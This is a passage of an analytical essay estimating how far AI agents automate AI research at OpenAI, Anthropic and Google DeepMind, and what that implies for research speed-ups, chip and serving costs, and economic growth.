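| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

People still make most of the important decisions. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that when researchers named core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some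 researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights.

AI writes more than 75% of production code at Google DeepMind, according to another Russian report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). But agents made only 11.9% of code changes without any human work in September 2026, up from 7.5% in April.

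AI systems seem more capable on benchmarks than in work inside AI companies. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that would take a person 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, whereas tasks at work depend on other tasks and other people, and their goals can change along the way. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, according to OpenAI's internal data, agents reliably handle much shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October.

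### Why 46% of tasks is not an automated share of 0.46

In the growth models, the automated share f covers all the work in a sector and weights each task by its importance to output. OpenAI's 46% covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to give to agents. Researchers are more likely to hand over work they expect an agent to manage, and OpenAI cautions that changes in what they hand over may explain part of the rise since March. The figure includes almost none of the work of choosing a research direction, although much depends on that choice.

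A success rate also leaves out the time people spend checking results. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours in all, and complete 46 of them. If a person needs half an hour to check each result, checking takes 50 hours and redoing the 54 failures takes 162, so the agents save 88 hours, or 29%. If checking takes an hour per task, they save only 13%. Some successes also depend on human help. In the six months before September, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

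If f were 0.46 and there were no weak links, each 1% increase in AI labour would raise the combined work of researchers and agents by 0.46%. OpenAI's agents did about 11 times as much work per researcher in October as in May, so combined research labour would have tripled in those five months. If labour supplies a third of research input and computing supplies the rest, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, total research input would have risen by about 44%. A laboratory could compare this prediction with its actual rate of progress.

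To measure f properly, a laboratory would have to list all its research tasks, including decisions, and weight each by its cost. It would count a task as automated only if agents could do it for less than a person would cost, including the cost of checking and failed attempts. A more direct method would be to give randomly chosen teams more agents, without changing their staff or their computing for experiments, and measure how much faster they progressed. If 10% more agent labour raised the combined work of people and agents by 1%, f would be about 0.1. Repeating the experiment with many more agents would show whether the effect shrinks, as it should if some human tasks are weak links.

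One of OpenAI's surveys comes closer to this than the success rates do, because it measures the agents' contribution to research rather than counting completed tasks. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of the team's headcount or, asked separately, 30% of its computing. With the same weights of one third for people and two thirds for computing, losing that many people would cut research effort by about 16%, and losing that much computing would cut it by about 21%. Researchers therefore valued the agents at roughly a fifth of their team's effort, though this is a guess by the people who use them.

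### Whether AI research has sped up

The evidence differs between companies. METR studied Anthropic's internal records and concluded in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version, so outsiders can't check it.

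OpenAI's leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on a version of Epoch AI's capability index, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for progress since late 2024. Google DeepMind's index, based on 92 tests, has risen about 30% faster since April 2026, but the difference could be due to chance. In its October report, DeepMind found no significant speed-up in research and attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more investment and computing. Six weeks later, the head of the laboratory credited AI self-improvement for its faster progress, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief as Gemini narrows*. The October report relied partly on interviews with 12 senior staff, so neither it nor the later statement is conclusive evidence of whether AI is speeding up the laboratory's progress.

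Another measure is pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text more accurately. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the company's latest models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR (2026) calculated from this record that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

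That ratio is so large partly because the earlier period was slow. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most progress came from other stages of training. He also reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By*, OpenAI credits the fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, so faster progress need not come from automation.

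AI has probably sped up AI research at some companies, and the best estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is large. The speed-up alone is weak evidence about f, because the companies added computing and staff at the same time.

### Chips and running costs

Chip research has the largest weight in the four-term condition, but there is much less public evidence about it than about software. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that Google has used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, in hardware design. It gives figures only for a software result, in which AlphaEvolve made a calculation used in training Gemini models 23% faster and cut total training time by about 1%. The two figures imply that this calculation took up only about 5% of training time, so a large improvement in it made little difference to the total,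 as in the models with weak links.

OpenAI's first in-house chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much text per unit of power as the commercial systems tested, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. That lets a power station support more AI labour, but it isn't evidence that AI designed the chip, since people can design better chips too. A higher fH would require AI to take over work such as planning circuits, testing prototypes and improving factory processes. Several of these tasks need physical equipment, and progress on them is limited by how fast experiments can be run.

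*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of running AI to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. AI contributes to this itself. The Tribune also reports that one of OpenAI's models helped improve the software that serves the company's models, which cut serving costs by 20%, so the same budget buys 25% more AI labour. Agents complete only a quarter of serving-code tasks alone, so AI can evidently lower its own costs while people still do much of the work.

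But users spend much of the saving on more capable models and more computation. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used $23,000 or more. Agents did about 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, at a cost of very roughly $50 an hour. That is cheap compared with hiring an AI researcher, but expensive compared with hiring people for most other jobs. Failed attempts raise the cost, since at a success rate of 46% a laboratory pays for about two attempts for each success. If the cost of a given ability keeps falling 13-fold a year, price will soon stop being the main obstacle to using today's agents, though physical work would still require paying for a robot.

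### Research first or ordinary work first

Some researchers expect AI to automate AI research first and to use the resulting progress to automate everything else. Others expect growth to rise because AI takes over ordinary work across the economy, with research playing a smaller part. *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues), a report on an expert workshop in July 2025, describes a related split. Some observers expect fully automated AI research and rapid acceleration, while others see today's research tools as a mundane extension of earlier software.

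Research has advantages as a starting point because the work takes place on computers, many results are easy to check, and an AI company can use a new agent in its own offices without persuading a customer. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, the case with fully automated software research was the first to take off. Research can also change suddenly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes a model that, after a single upgrade, began solving long-standing mathematics problems one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027.

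The case for automating ordinary work starts from the fact that extra research effort outside AI brings small gains that take years to arrive, while replacing workers in production raises output as soon as the replacements are in place. Research also has bottlenecks, especially computing for experiments. AI that could do everything a researcher does, including judging ideas, working with colleagues and running physical experiments, could also do many other jobs, so research might not be fully automated much earlier than other work.

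The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of growth. AI research can speed up while the economy does not, and judging by the estimates for Anthropic, this seems to be happening already. A better model adds to output only when someone uses it to produce more. Research therefore seems likely to accelerate first, and a large rise in economic growth will probably have to wait until AI takes over ordinary work, including physical work. The order would reverse if a shortage of computing power stalled AI research while today's models continued to spread.

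### The record in the wider economy

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, more than 60% do. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% counting the effect of the stock-market boom. He called the productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Data centres add to the stock of AI labour, but automation in production should show up as higher productivity.

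These figures suggest that the automated share of production, fY, is still very small. If AI labour grows about tenfold a year and there are no weak links, an fY of 13% would raise the combined work of people and AI by about 35% a year. Even an fY of 1% would raise it by 2.3% a year, enough to add about one and a half percentage points to output growth before capital adjusted. Such a sustained increase would be hard to miss. So fY is below 1%, or weak links already limit the effect, or much of the new AI labour goes into research and other work that doesn't yet produce anything for sale. Any of these would leave production far from the 13% threshold.

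In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. The adoption figures fit their argument. A company that buys an agent still has to decide who checks its work, who is liable for its mistakes and which procedures to change.

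Davidson replies to such arguments that the rewards for removing obstacles would be enormous, and that one country doing so would be enough. China's economy grew nearly 10% a year for four decades, mostly by catching up with richer countries, and individual businesses often grow 30% a year. OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents 11-fold in five months. An organisation can therefore change quickly when its staff build the technology themselves, but few hospitals, builders or government offices could do the same.

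The feedback between AI, chips and investment runs mainly through AI laboratories, chip makers, power companies and data-centre builders, so it doesn't depend on every organisation adapting. These industries have strong reasons to move fast, but they are a small part of the economy. If they started at 2% of output and grew 100% a year while the rest of the economy grew 2%, total growth would start at about 4% and take around five years to reach 30%.
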